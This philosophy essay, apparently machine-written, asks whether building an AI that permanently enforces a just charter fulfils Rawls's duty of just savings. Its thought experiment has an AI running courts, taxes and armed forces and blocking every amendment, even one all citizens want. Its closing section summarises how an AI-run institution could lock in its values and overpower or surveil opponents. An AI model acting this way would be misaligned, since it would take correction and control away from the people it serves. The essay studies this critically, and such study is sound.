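# Whether locking in a just AI objective fulfils or violates the duty of just savings

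## What is the duty of just savings, and what would it mean to lock in an AI objective?

The duty of just savings is the American philosopher John Rawls's (1921–2002) account of what people now alive owe to later generations. He set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and revised it in later books. Rawls argued that they owe a fair share of the saving a society needs to establish and keep just institutions, meaning its main political, legal and economic arrangements when these satisfy principles of justice. Until now, a generation could pass on such institutions but could not ensure that they would last, because its successors were free to neglect or wreck them. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end that uncertainty by running institutions on a fixed objective that nobody can later change. A generation that built such a system might fulfil its duty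 to its successors in full, or it might withhold part of what it owes them.

Suppose a society's institutions are already roughly just, with free elections, honest courts, and taxes that work to the advantage of the poorest. Its people, the founders, worry that these institutions won't last. They write a charter stating what justice requires and build an AI system to run the courts, elections, tax system and armed forces according to it. They also build the system to resist every later change to the charter, even one that every living citizen wants. A woman born eighty years later grows up with fair trials, honest vote counts and enough money to live on. She can vote on whatever the charter leaves open, but neither she nor anyone else can change the charter. Have the founders given her what they owed her?

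### The parts of Rawls's theory that bear on the case

Rawls wanted principles that free and equal people could accept as fair, although they disagree about religion, morality and how to live. He imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, psychology and politics, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or aims, or which generation they belong to. Rawls called this imagined choice the original position. The veil is meant to stop people who already hold power from bargaining for rules that favour them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*.

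The original position is a thought experiment, and Rawls said that anyone can enter it at any time by reasoning within its limits. The choosers in it select principles to govern their society in perpetuity, so permanent principles are consistent with Rawls's theory. But someone born eighty years after the founders can go through the same reasoning and ask whether fair choosers would pick the charter. The AI will keep following the founders' conclusion, whatever that person concludes.

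Rawls argued that the choosers would settle on two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties: freedom of conscience, thought, expression and association, the integrity of the person, equal political liberties and the protections of the rule of law. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows differences of income, wealth and power only where they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls called this last condition the difference principle. The first principle has strict priority, so a society may not trade basic liberties for income. A charter that no vote can change is in some tension with the equal political liberties that the first principle protects.

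Because principles for institutions need people to act on them, Rawls held that everyone has a natural duty of justice. The duty is natural in the sense that it binds people whether or not they have promised anything. It requires them to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and to help bring about just arrangements that do not exist yet, so long as this does not demand too much sacrifice. Rawls tied saving to this duty because a society has to reach a certain level of civilization before anyone can uphold just institutions in it. The founders could cite the duty to defend what they did. The position of the woman born eighty years later is odder, because she can comply with her institutions but they no longer depend on her support.

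A sense of justice normally moves people to do their part. For Rawls, this is the ability to understand and reason about what justice requires, together with an effective desire to do it. He counted it as one of two "moral powers", along with the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choosers in the original position want principles under which they can develop and use both powers.

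The duty of just savings requires each generation to put aside a fair share towards establishing and preserving just institutions for later ones, at a rate that depends on how developed the society already is. In the later formulation given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the fair share is the one that the members of any generation would adopt for themselves and would want all earlier generations to have followed. Once just institutions are secure, the duty shrinks to maintaining them and their material base.

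Saving is also part of the second principle, whose final statement in *A Theory of Justice* requires inequalities to benefit the least advantaged in a way "consistent with the just savings principle", as Picchio notes in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (2024).

### What the founders would be fixing

An AI objective is the set of goals and rules that developers build an AI system to act on. Choosing the objective and getting a machine to follow it are separate tasks. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, calls the first normative and the second technical. As an example of the technical task going wrong, he describes a program trained to maximise its score in a racing game, which drove in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

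Gabriel also doubts that engineers can solve the technical task first and then load whichever values they like. The methods he discusses train a system to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, but it fits rights rather badly, and Rawls's first principle is a list of rights. Language models take instructions in ordinary prose, which has probably weakened that worry since 2020, at least about stating the charter. A system may still fail to keep to its charter under pressure, but the founders' case assumes that theirs does keep to it.

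Lock-in means fixing an objective or an institution so that later people cannot in practice change it. A constitution without an amending clause is therefore not locked in if a determined population can set it aside, whereas a charter with a generous amending clause is locked in if the machine that counts the votes will never certify an amendment. Some older institutions have a weak form of lock-in. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes the long life of some religious practices and political institutions partly to texts that people can store and copy unchanged. But people still have to interpret a text, and each generation of judges does so afresh. An AI could keep the interpreter the same as well as the text, for millions of years or longer if the claims in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) are right.

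The founders could lock in particular policies, such as a tax rate or the sentence for burglary. They could instead lock in constitutional principles, such as Rawls's two, and leave policy to later voters. Or they could lock in only a procedure for revising policies and principles, such as a rule that two votes held ten years apart can change anything except the rule itself. Their charter consists of principles, and the AI blocks every procedure for revising them.

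Fixing the principles also fixes many policies, because somebody has to apply the principles. Suppose a society can choose among three economic policies. The first gives the least advantaged group 3 units of income and the most advantaged group 3, the second gives them 4 and 6, and the third gives them 5 and 12. If the difference principle requires a society to maximise the income of the least advantaged, the society must choose 5 and 12. Picchio, who uses these figures, thinks that this misreads Rawls. Rawls later wrote that the principle does not require endless growth, and that the priority of liberty rules out forcing people into highly productive work. A society that prefers to work less may therefore choose 4 and 6, and arguably 3 and 3.

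Picchio also describes a rival reading by the philosopher Samuel Freeman. It requires that the poorest get as much as possible of all the goods Rawls counts, including control over their working lives, even if this lowers their incomes. An AI that sets taxes must apply one of these readings. The founders may never have noticed that they disagreed about which one is right, and after lock-in everyone lives under whichever one the AI applies.

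The first principle raises the same problem. Rawls gave no formula for weighing one basic liberty against another, as when free speech conflicts with security in a hate speech case, or with fair political influence in a dispute over campaign money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reasonable people will often disagree about such conflicts, and democratic or judicial procedures have to settle them, sometimes wrongly. Unless the founders expressly left these questions open, they have given the system permanent authority to settle them.

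### Two readings of "a just objective"

When the founders call their charter just, the charter may actually state what justice requires, or the founders may only sincerely believe that it does. The case looks very different depending on which is true.

If the charter is in fact just, the woman born eighty years later never has a reason of justice to replace it. She loses only the ability to make changes that would not increase justice, though she might have wanted some of them for other reasons. Anyone who objects on her behalf has to argue that people have a claim to control their institutions even when that control would improve nothing. If the founders merely believe the charter is just, people may need to change it to repair its faults, and losing the ability to do so could be a catastrophe. So a person could consistently think lock-in fulfils the duty when the charter is just and violates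 it when the charter only seems just.

But the founders cannot tell which situation they are in, because a sincere belief feels the same whether or not it is true. In 1690, John Locke started from people with equal political rights and argued for a constitution that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reserved political power for a small class of propertied white men. Locke thought this constitution was legitimate, and if his admirers had owned a machine like the founders', the machine might still be enforcing it.

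Gabriel thinks the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection, and that this doesn't require identifying the true moral theory first. Founders who followed this approach could at least say they had not imposed their own moral beliefs on their contemporaries. But they could seek endorsement only from people alive at the time, and the charter would mostly govern people born later.

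### Two views of the debt

On the fulfilment view, the founders have met the duty of just savings in full, because the duty's purpose is that later people should live under just institutions, and the founders have secured that. Other generations pass on institutions that the next one may ruin, but the woman born eighty years later and her grandchildren do not face that risk. If she complains that she cannot change the charter, a defender of this view will reply that no change could make her institutions more just. Saving is a means to just institutions, so the founders do not cheat their heirs by leaving them the institutions themselves instead of the means to build them.

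On the reform view, the founders still owe her something, because a generation meets the duty only if it also passes on the ability to change institutions and whatever people need to judge them. This is arguable because Rawls's idea of saving is broad. According to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*, the capital he had in mind includes "knowledge and culture" and "techniques and skills" as well as money. The choosers in the original position also want to use their sense of justice, and they would presumably object if their ancestors had left them nothing to use it on. A defender of this view would call the woman a tenant, because she has a house she may live in but not alter.

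The reform view requires both civic competence and the power of reform, and people can have one without the other. Civic competence is the knowledge, skills and sense of justice that people need to judge their institutions. The power of reform is the legal and practical ability to change them. Suppose the founders relent and let a two-thirds vote amend the charter. Citizens would then have the power of reform, but they would lack civic competence if, eighty years on, nobody understood how a court works because no human had run one in living memory. If instead the schools taught everyone law, history and political argument to a high standard while the AI kept blocking every amendment, citizens could see what was wrong with the charter but couldn't change it. The founders' system, as built, removes the power of reform entirely. Its effect on civic competence is harder to predict, because it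 depends on whether people keep up abilities they rarely need to use.

### Existing work on the question

Rawls died in 2002 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Rawls (1921—2002)*) and wrote nothing about AI, so any verdict on the founders extends his theory to a new case. A literature search found no author who applies just savings directly to AI lock-in, though one may exist.

Two papers each address part of the question. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) treats AI as a matter of justice between generations, but it is about access to AI and the energy and infrastructure AI uses. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) discusses lock-in. It argues that values fixed into systems of government persist after moral understanding has moved past them, and so keep people from contesting them. This is close to the reform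 view, but the paper is speculating about a world around 2049 and is weak evidence.

On the savings side, the closest work is the economist Kobayashi's *Artificial Intelligence and Society*, a series of columns that in 2023 discussed just savings in relation to climate change and public debt. Kobayashi argues that a generation can agree to save and then break the agreement, because the people who would object are not yet alive. An AI that nobody can overrule would be one solution. Kobayashi instead looks for a solution in how people understand the worth of their own lives, and he treats the system of justice as an asset that generations hand down.

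The argument can be written mathematically. Let $q_t$ be the moral value of the system of justice in period $t$, and $p_t$ the value of what individuals do in that period. Kobayashi assumes that $q_t = \alpha p_t$, because the system is valuable as a means for people to pursue their own good, and that $p_t = \beta q_{t+1}$, because what people do is valuable for what it adds to the next period's system. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0 and 1. Substituting gives $q_t = \alpha\beta\, q_{t+1}$, and applying this over $N$ periods gives $q_t = (\alpha\beta)^N q_{t+N}$. If the system is going to collapse $N$ periods from now, then $q_{t+N}$ is zero, and so is the system's value today.

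That result favours the founders, since their AI rules out collapse. The second equation is less favourable to them, because it depends on people renewing the system of justice through their own innovations, and a charter that nobody may revise leaves little room for that. Kobayashi adds elsewhere in the series that an AI learns from data much as people do, and so stays fallible however much it knows. However, he offers his account as an alternative to Rawls's, so a Rawlsian founder could consistently reject the second equation.

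## What must each generation save, and when has it saved enough?

The founders claim to have fulfilled the duty of just savings, so it matters how much that duty required of them. Rawls (1999) discusses the duty in section 44 of *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, pp. 251–258). He thought nobody could yet say exactly how much a generation should save, and he hoped only to rule out extremes. But he did say what the saving is for, and a generation can use that purpose to work out when it may stop.

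Rawls comes to the question of savings by asking how high the minimum income should be. The difference principle seems to demand a very high one, paid for by taxing the better off until everyone has nearly the same. Rawls replies on page 252 that the principle concerns the long-term prospects of the least advantaged, including those born later. Each generation must therefore maintain its culture and just institutions and also set aside some capital, such as machinery or education. If the government keeps raising the minimum, taxes eventually leave too little to save, or they damage the economy so much that the poor end up worse off. The minimum should stop rising as soon as it reaches either of these limits. To find that point, the government must know how much the society ought to save.

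### Why the difference principle cannot set the rate

The difference principle can't determine how much each generation should save. If it applied to generations as it does to social classes, saving would be arranged to benefit the worst-off generation. But in a society that saves, the worst-off generation is normally the earliest, and saving makes it poorer. Later generations can't compensate it. Rawls concludes on pages 253 and 254 that the difference principle would require no saving at all, or too little for everyone to exercise the equal liberties effectively. For example, a country too poor to run honest courts would have to stay that poor because saving would make its first generation worse off.

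Utilitarians, who want the largest total of well-being, have the opposite problem. Capital saved now can produce far more later, for far more people, so almost any sacrifice today looks worthwhile. In *The good news about just saving*, a talk from June 2020, Mogensen mentions a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the best policy is to save at least two thirds of everything the economy produces. Rawls objected that such policies make poor generations suffer for the benefit of much richer ones. A utilitarian can lower the required saving by discounting the welfare of later people, but Rawls rejected this too, in section 45. He saw no reason to give a person's claims less weight because she was born later, and he thought the discount only makes up for a mistake in the utilitarian principle.

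Even a moderate rate requires early generations to save for benefits they will never see. Kant found it disconcerting that earlier generations would work on a building that only the last would live in. Rawls answers on page 254 that nobody can change the direction in which benefits flow, so the flow itself is neither just nor unjust, but institutions can deal with it unjustly.

### A schedule with an end point

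The choosers in the original position don't know whether their society is rich or poor, agricultural or industrial. A savings rate that is easy for a rich society could cause hunger in a poor one, so they choose a schedule that assigns a rate to each level of development. Rawls expects the rates to start low and rise as saving gets easier.

Rawls argues (p. 255) that the choosers won't agree to very high savings rates for the early stages, because they might turn out to live then and would have to keep the agreement in good faith. They won't agree to zero either, since they gain if their predecessors saved. To find a rate in between, they imagine themselves as parents and compare what they would put aside for their children and grandchildren with what they would feel entitled to claim from their own parents and grandparents. The rate for that stage is the amount that seems fair from both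 sides, allowing for the improvement in living standards.

Some invented numbers show how a schedule works. Suppose that just institutions need a stock of capital, in Rawls's broad sense, worth 100, and that a society starts with 60. Each generation must enlarge the stock by 5% while it is below 70 and by 10% from there, until it reaches 100. If $K_t$ is the stock that generation $t$ inherits and $s(K_t)$ is the rate for a stock of that size, then

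$$K_{t+1} = \min\{100,\ (1 + s(K_t))\,K_t\}$$

The generations then fare as follows, with figures rounded to one decimal place.

| Generation | Inherits | Adds | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 3.0 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 63.0 | 3.2 | 66.2 |
| 3 | 66.2 | 3.3 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 69.5 | 3.5 | 72.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 7.3 | 80.2 |
| 6 | 80.2 | 8.0 | 88.2 |
| 7 | 88.2 | 8.8 | 97.1 |
| 8 | 97.1 | 2.9 | 100.0 |
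| 9 and later | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The fifth generation adds twice as much as the fourth only because this schedule has just two rates, and a realistic schedule would rise more smoothly. The eighth generation inherits about 97 and needs to add only about 3, although it is richer than the seventh, which added almost 9. It has to save less because the purpose of saving was to reach 100, and earlier generations had nearly done so.

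For Rawls, the accumulation stage ends once just institutions are firmly established and people can effectively exercise all the basic liberties. Required net saving then falls to zero, and the steady-state stage begins. Saving is zero only in net terms, because the ninth generation and the ninetieth still have to replace worn-out buildings and train new judges. In that sense, no generation ever finishes the task. The founders want their AI to take over this maintenance for good, which goes well beyond bringing the stock up to 100.

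A society at 100 need not be rich. Rawls says on page 257 that people want meaningful work in free association with others, and that beyond some point great wealth is more likely to hinder this than to help. He also holds that the choosers set the end of saving in advance, "although only the general outlines can be discerned", and that circumstances will settle the details. The founders could point out that Rawls, too, fixes the goal before the saving is complete, but their critics could reply that he leaves the details open.

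In Picchio's account of Rawls's ranking, the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity come before just savings, which comes before the difference principle. A government should therefore make the required saving first, then do as much as it can for its poorest citizens. Suppose the fifth generation could raise the incomes of its poorest members by adding 4 to the stock instead of 7.3. The difference principle alone would favour doing so, but the savings principle rules it out. Rawls tries to make this fair to the poor by having the choosers fix the schedule from the standpoint of the least advantaged in each generation. In practice, he says on page 258, the poor save mostly by accepting policies that leave them somewhat worse off but benefit later people.

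### What it would cost to finish early

The schedule also limits what anyone can demand of a generation. Rawls writes that each age must do its fair share and that nobody can require more (section 46, p. 263). The first generation in the example owes 3. To finish the accumulation at once, it would have to add 40, two thirds of what it inherited. The seventh generation would have to add about 11.8 instead of 8.8, so it would give its successors much less beyond what it owes.

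People may save more than they owe, but somebody has to go without. Rawls discusses the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that the immense growth of capital before the First World War depended on great inequality, because the newly rich invested their money instead of spending it. For Rawls, a society that breaks the limits on saving must show that the people it wrongs would have suffered a greater injury if it had kept to those limits. Gains to their descendants are not enough. If the founders paid for their AI by cutting support for their poorest contemporaries, they couldn't justify this by pointing to the benefits for the woman born eighty years later.

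On the other hand, AI might make saving much less of a burden, and Rawls lets the rate rise as the burden falls. If an AI could bring the stock from 88 to 100 with almost no burden on anyone, the fair share of the generation that had it might be the whole remaining 12. This is probably the best support in section 44 for a generation that wants to finish at once. But it covers only the accumulation, and Rawls does not ask a generation in that section to do its successors' maintenance for them.

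### Why self-interested people would save at all

All this assumes that the choosers would agree to save, and it is hard to see why they would. Rawls supposes that they want as much as they can get for themselves and know they are all contemporaries. They cannot change whether earlier generations saved, and either way they will be better off if they consume everything.

In 1971 Rawls answered by changing the choosers' motives. He asked readers to think of the choosers as representing family lines, so that they care about their descendants and will save for them. The philosopher Jane English objected, in a passage Picchio quotes, that this builds the conclusion into the premises. The theory was supposed to show why people owe something to their successors, but Rawls had assumed that the choosers care about their descendants.

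The 1999 text keeps the family lines and adds the condition that the choosers must wish all earlier generations to have followed the principle they adopt (p. 255). According to the preface, Rawls made the revisions in 1975 for a German translation, so they come before the books in which he gave up the appeal to family feeling altogether.

In those later books, *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls relies on the condition alone and applies it to every earlier generation. English had suggested this in 1976, in an article usually dated 1977, and Rawls also credited the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit. The choosers are self-interested again, but they can no longer save nothing while hoping that their ancestors saved a great deal. The same condition will matter when the founders have to defend their charter.

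Mogensen thinks this is an improvement but finds it unclear what "want" means. Every sacrifice by an ancestor makes the choosers richer, so the principle they would most like their ancestors to have followed is extremely demanding. If they must adopt that principle, Rawls again faces the excessive saving rates he wanted to avoid.

Mogensen also asks what justifies the condition, since Rawls sets no similar condition on the principles that apply within a generation. The philosopher Daniel Attas has defended it as an application of Rawls's general requirement that a principle be one everybody could act on. Mogensen replies that everybody could act on a rule of saving nothing, and that self-interested people would do better by following it, whatever their ancestors had done.

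His most awkward objection is that saving affects who gets born. If a society had saved more or less, people would have had children at different times and with different partners, and after enough generations it would contain entirely different people. Choosers who are glad to be alive might therefore want their ancestors to have saved exactly what they did, since otherwise the choosers would almost certainly not exist. But it would be absurd to conclude that whatever their ancestors saved was just. The choosers also can't pretend that they would have existed anyway, because Rawls doesn't let them reason from false premises.

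Mogensen's repair is to have the choosers follow evidential decision theory, under which people should pick the option they would be happiest to learn they had picked, whether or not picking it causes anything good. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, they should pick the option they expect to cause the best result.

The difference matters because Rawls assumes that everyone complies with the principle the choosers select, in the past as well as the future. If a woman in the original position chooses the schedule in the table, she learns that her ancestors kept to it and that she may well have inherited 80 or 100. If she chooses to save nothing, she learns that they saved nothing and that she has only 60. She can't change what they did, but an evidential reasoner will choose the schedule if the good news outweighs what she gives up by saving. The problem about existence also disappears,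 because she already knows that she exists and can't learn anything more about it from her choice of principle.

Mogensen argues that Rawls needed evidential reasoning all along, even for principles within one generation. The many people in the original position have to agree, and Rawls ignores the possibility that they won't, on the ground that they all reason alike. This is easy to justify if each person treats her own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, and surprisingly hard otherwise. The argument is a good answer to the charge that evidential reasoning is just another device to get the right answer, although people who accept causal decision theory will still find the choosers irrational.

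Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, apply the repair to a harder case, in which the first generation could consume everything and leave no descendants. Choosers might reason that later people's existence depends on their choice but their own does not, so they must be the first generation and have every reason to consume everything. This inference works only if the choice causes later people to exist. If the choice is merely evidence about how many generations there are, the choosers can't conclude that they are the first, and they may prefer to learn that they could belong to a later, richer generation.

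But the paper's conclusion is far from Rawls's. The paper assumes that the choosers maximise expected well-being and concludes that they would aim for the highest expected average well-being of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that saving leaves the first generation with a well-being of 1 and gives an even chance that a second generation will exist, with a well-being of 13. The average is 7 if the second generation exists and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected average is 4. If not saving gives an average of 5, the choosers shouldn't save.

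Rawls wrote his book to provide an alternative to utilitarianism, and this principle is a form of it. It also never lets a generation stop saving while more saving would raise expected average well-being, even after its institutions are just. A Rawlsian can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the assumption about expected well-being. Mogensen points out in his talk that evidential reasoners can also be very cautious, so they would still have a motive to save without the utilitarian principle.

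### Should saving ever stop?

Rawls lets a society keep saving after it reaches 100 if its members want to. *Are generational savings unjust?* (Gaspart and Gosseries, 2007) argues that for a Rawlsian this extra saving is unfair in principle, with some exceptions. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) explains who loses by it. Suppose the ninth generation inherits 100 and could pass on 104. If it passes on the extra 4 instead of spending it on its own poorest members, those people are poorer than they needed to be, and the benefit goes to a generation that would have inherited 100 anyway. Gosseries concludes that each generation should normally pass on exactly as much as it inherited.

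He agrees with Rawls that a generation below 100 must save even though this makes its poorest members worse off. His reason is that the basic liberties take priority, and people can't rely on them until their society can afford stable institutions. He says the aim is to set up such institutions as quickly as possible. On this view, a generation at 88 has a stronger reason to reach 100 than Rawls gives it. Once it reaches 100, however, it owes whatever is left over to its own poor.

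The founders, whose institutions are already roughly just, would therefore have to explain why they spent money on an AI instead. Gosseries does allow one kind of extra saving that might help their case. If a generation could predict that an earthquake would ruin its successors, it would have to save more, so that they did not end up worse off through something beyond their control. The founders might say that a future coup is like an earthquake, and for children born after the coup, it is. But Gosseries also thinks people should normally bear the consequences of their own choices, and a generation that lets its courts decay has made a choice. The founders' case is stronger if they built the AI to protect those children rather than the people who would have neglected the courts.

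Picchio criticises Rawls for never offering the choosers a rival savings principle, and he supplies one. It requires the same saving as Rawls's schedule until institutions are secure, and then requires every generation to leave its successors at least somewhat richer. His illustration gives the general level of income and wealth for each generation.

| Principle | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones |
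|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's schedule | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Continuing growth | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

The choosers don't know how many generations there will be, so Picchio thinks they can't work out the probability of belonging to any one of them. If they were as cautious as possible, they would choose the principle with the best worst outcome, which is no saving, because the first generation then gets 2 instead of 1. Picchio argues that such caution makes sense only when a bad outcome would be intolerable, and that saving at a modest rate is tolerable. Since the choosers have little to lose and a lot to gain, they should pick the principle with the best possible outcome, a rule that decision theorists call maximax. By that rule, Rawls's schedule is better than no saving, and continuing growth is better than both.

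Picchio discusses an ugly consequence of maximax. A society could keep every generation at 1 except the last, which would inherit an enormous fortune. Maximax seems to favour this arrangement because its best possible outcome is better than that of continuing growth. Picchio replies that the choosers can imagine being in the first generation but not the last, because nobody can know how many more will follow. This reply seems weak, because people can belong to the last generation without knowing it, and the mere possibility of belonging to the first was enough to create the problem Picchio set out to solve.

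Picchio has two further arguments that don't need maximax, and they are probably stronger. The first is that people in the steady-state stage seem to be free riding, because they receive a great deal from their predecessors and don't have to improve on it. Rawls could answer that they still do the maintenance, and that choosers in a fair position agreed to the terms. The second argument draws on the economist Benjamin Friedman, who links growth to liberal values and stagnation to declining trust in democratic institutions. Picchio admits that this is controversial, but if Friedman is right, a society may need growth just to keep its institutions from getting worse, and even Rawls would have to require that growth as part of maintenance.

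On Picchio's view, no generation can end the duty to save by making institutions secure. The founders would owe their successors growth as well as a sound charter, and the woman born eighty years later would owe her successors the same. The required saving might become very small in a rich society, because each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. It might even disappear if growth ended scarcity, but Picchio leaves open whether a finite planet could support endless growth.

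The founders' AI runs the tax system, so it has to apply one of these views to her generation once the stock reaches 100. If it follows Rawls, they may decide whether to save more. If it follows Gaspart and Gosseries, it will normally stop them from saving more, and if it follows Picchio, it will force them to save.

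## Why might a locked-in just objective be the fullest way to meet the duty?

Whichever savings rate their AI applied, the founders could claim to have made their just institutions last, which no earlier generation could do. The argument that this fulfils the duty in full has five steps:

1. The purpose of saving is to establish and preserve just institutions, not to make later people rich.
2. The choosers in the original position fix that purpose before any saving begins. In Rawls's words, the end of saving is "set up in advance".
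3. Once a society has just institutions and the means to run them, justice asks its members only to maintain them.
4. An AI could maintain them more securely and more cheaply than people can.
5. So a generation that installs such an AI meets its own duty in full and lightens the burden on everyone who comes later.

Rawls's text supports the first three steps fairly well. He describes the savings principle as an interpretation of the natural duty to uphold and further just institutions (p. 257). In a note to *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which Picchio quotes, he adds that net saving may become unnecessary once a just basic structure is "safely secured". The word "safely" supports the founders' case, because institutions that the next government could wreck are not safe. On the purpose of saving, the choosers agree on the principles of justice before they agree on a savings principle, so a later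 generation can't count piling up wealth or conquering its neighbours as its share of just saving.

Rawls also says that the choosers have every reason to want just institutions to be stable (pp. 295–296), and he describes two things that can make them unstable. People are tempted to shirk, since a man who dodges his taxes still benefits from honest courts. And people who are willing to pay may stop if they suspect that others aren't paying. An AI that collected every tax would solve both problems, because nobody could shirk and the woman born eighty years later would have no reason to suspect that her neighbours weren't paying.

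For stability, Rawls relies mainly on citizens' shared sense of justice, backed by public institutions that remove the temptation to shirk. He worries that if people felt less committed to just arrangements, stability might require more coercion by the sovereign, and he sees no reason to run that risk. An AI that commands the armed forces is about as coercive a sovereign as anyone could build, so the founders would get the stability Rawls wanted by a method he hoped to avoid.

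### Kant's building

The founders also have an answer to Kant's complaint in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) that earlier generations work on a building that only the last generation will live in. The founders can't let the dead enjoy the just institutions they helped build, but they can keep those institutions from collapsing.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each generation that inherits just institutions has a 5% chance of ruining them. On average, twenty generations will inherit them intact before they fail. If an AI cuts the chance to 0.1%, the average rises to a thousand. The eight generations that raised the stock of capital from 60 to 100 in the earlier example worked equally hard in both cases, but fifty times as many generations benefit from their work in the second.

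This is only a partial answer. The builders' labour is less likely to go to waste, but they still do all of it and get none of the reward. Rawls calls their sense of unfairness natural but "misplaced" (p. 254), and part of his reply is that every generation has aims of its own. No generation exists to serve another, and the earlier stages of saving don't get their meaning from the last one (p. 257). If he is right, the builders' lives had a point whether or not the building stands forever, and the founders can't treat the finished building as a goal that everyone born later must put ahead of their own aims.

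The founders might prefer another passage in Kant's essay. He argues that human beings need a master to make them obey laws that are valid for everyone, because each of them is tempted to make an exception for himself. But any master would also be human, and would abuse his power unless he had a master too. An AI with no appetite for money or rank might end this regress of masters. Kant thought a complete solution was impossible, because nothing perfectly straight can be built from wood as crooked as humanity. The founders are human too, so the charter they wrote may share their flaws.

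He even hoped for a political order that could "maintain itself automatically", but he warned that human vitality might "fall asleep" if states were secure from one another. Just before he mentions the building, he claims that nature meant people to use their own reason to create everything beyond their animal existence, so that they would have only themselves to thank for it. The woman born eighty years later lives in the finished building, but she has done none of the work that he thought made people worthy of it.

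### Protecting later people from the generations in between

Constitutional theory helps the founders more than Kant does. Most constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, and critics have long complained that this lets the dead govern the living. Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that a constitution should lapse after nineteen years. Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, calls constitutions "double-edged swords" because the guarantees that protect coming generations from their predecessors also restrict their freedom to make their own rules. Gosseries (2014), in *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, nevertheless argues that concern for later generations can sometimes justify making a constitution hard to change.

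Suppose the ninth generation leaves a stock of 100, and the tenth stops training judges to cut taxes. The eleventh inherits 85 and a backlog of trials. Nobody in the eleventh could vote against the cuts, and politicians facing an election in two years gain little by protecting people who will be born in thirty. The eleventh gets what it is owed if a simple majority of the tenth can't repeal the rule that funds the courts.

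Courts have enforced such protections. In 1997 Chile's Supreme Court overturned the government's approval of a $350 million logging project in Tierra del Fuego. The constitution gave people a right to live in an environment free from contamination, and the court held that this right also protected future generations.

Such a rule takes a freedom from the tenth generation, but the duty of just savings already forbade that generation to use it. The founders can argue that their AI likewise takes from each generation only the power to withhold what it owes the next. This is probably their best argument, but it doesn't justify everything they did, because it supports blocking only changes that would wrong later people. The AI will block closing the courts, which would wrong them, but if the charter fixes the voting age, it will also block giving sixteen-year-olds the vote, which presumably would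 not.

The founders' system also differs from any constitution that courts have enforced so far, because the AI will enforce the charter whether or not the people then living go along with it. Gosseries asks in the 2008 article whether constitutions bind later generations at all. If one country claimed that its laws applied to foreigners living abroad, other countries would ignore it, and a generation could likewise ignore its ancestors' constitution and write a new one. A paper constitution therefore lasts only while enough living people go along with it, which makes its rigidity easier to accept.

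Defenders of rigid constitutions often compare a people that adopts one to a person who binds herself. A woman gives a friend her car keys before a party and tells him not to return them if she gets drunk. When he refuses to hand them over at midnight, he is respecting her wishes, because she made the decision while sober. In the same way, a people might deliberate carefully about its constitution and then stop itself from abandoning it in a panic. But the founders also bind people born eighty years later, who had no part in the decision.

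The comparison might still work if she and the founders belong to a single agent. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, discusses a "sequential" view, which he attributes to the philosopher Alessandro Ferrara, on which a people is one body extending across generations. In a passage he quotes, a constitutional court has to represent that whole body and keep the commitments of past generations from evaporating. The charter would then resemble a promise a people makes to itself. Gosseries defends the rival "serial" view, on which each living generation is sovereign in its turn. He connects this view with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

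Rawls is hard to place in this dispute. He describes the life of a people as a scheme of cooperation spread out over historical time, which sounds like Ferrara's view. But he also endorses the precept that "what touches all concerns all" (p. 256), and he thinks the original position satisfies it because the choosers take account of every generation's claims. That might show that everyone has virtually agreed to a savings principle, but not that everyone has agreed to the founders' charter, which particular people wrote at a particular time.

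The founders would do better to admit that they are binding other people. The law stops a trustee from spending a child's inheritance because the money belongs to the child, whether or not the trustee agreed to the law. Gosseries thinks the serial view can use grounds other than democratic legitimacy to deal with constitutions that change too often, so the founders don't have to reject that view. They could accept that the woman is sovereign in her own time and still argue that her grandchildren need protection from her, but they couldn't also tell her that the AI is carrying out her own wishes.

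### Could an AI do the maintenance?

This helps the founders only if an AI can look after institutions better than people can. Early claims that it could were tentative. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky discusses the idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but admits that his own treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it.

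Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a fuller case in 2022, in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought has since published. They assume an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and they consider how an institution that used it might fail:

- It might lose track of its values. Digital error correction would prevent almost all copying errors, and copies in many places would survive a local disaster.
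- Its staff might have aims of their own, as human officials do. Developers could build AI staff to pursue the institution's aims and test them in simulated emergencies.
- The AI staff might change their values as they learn. For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, or brief several copies in different ways and have them debate the answer.
- Outsiders might overthrow it. An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armed forces could build loyal AI systems that outnumbered any opponents, and it could watch those opponents closely.

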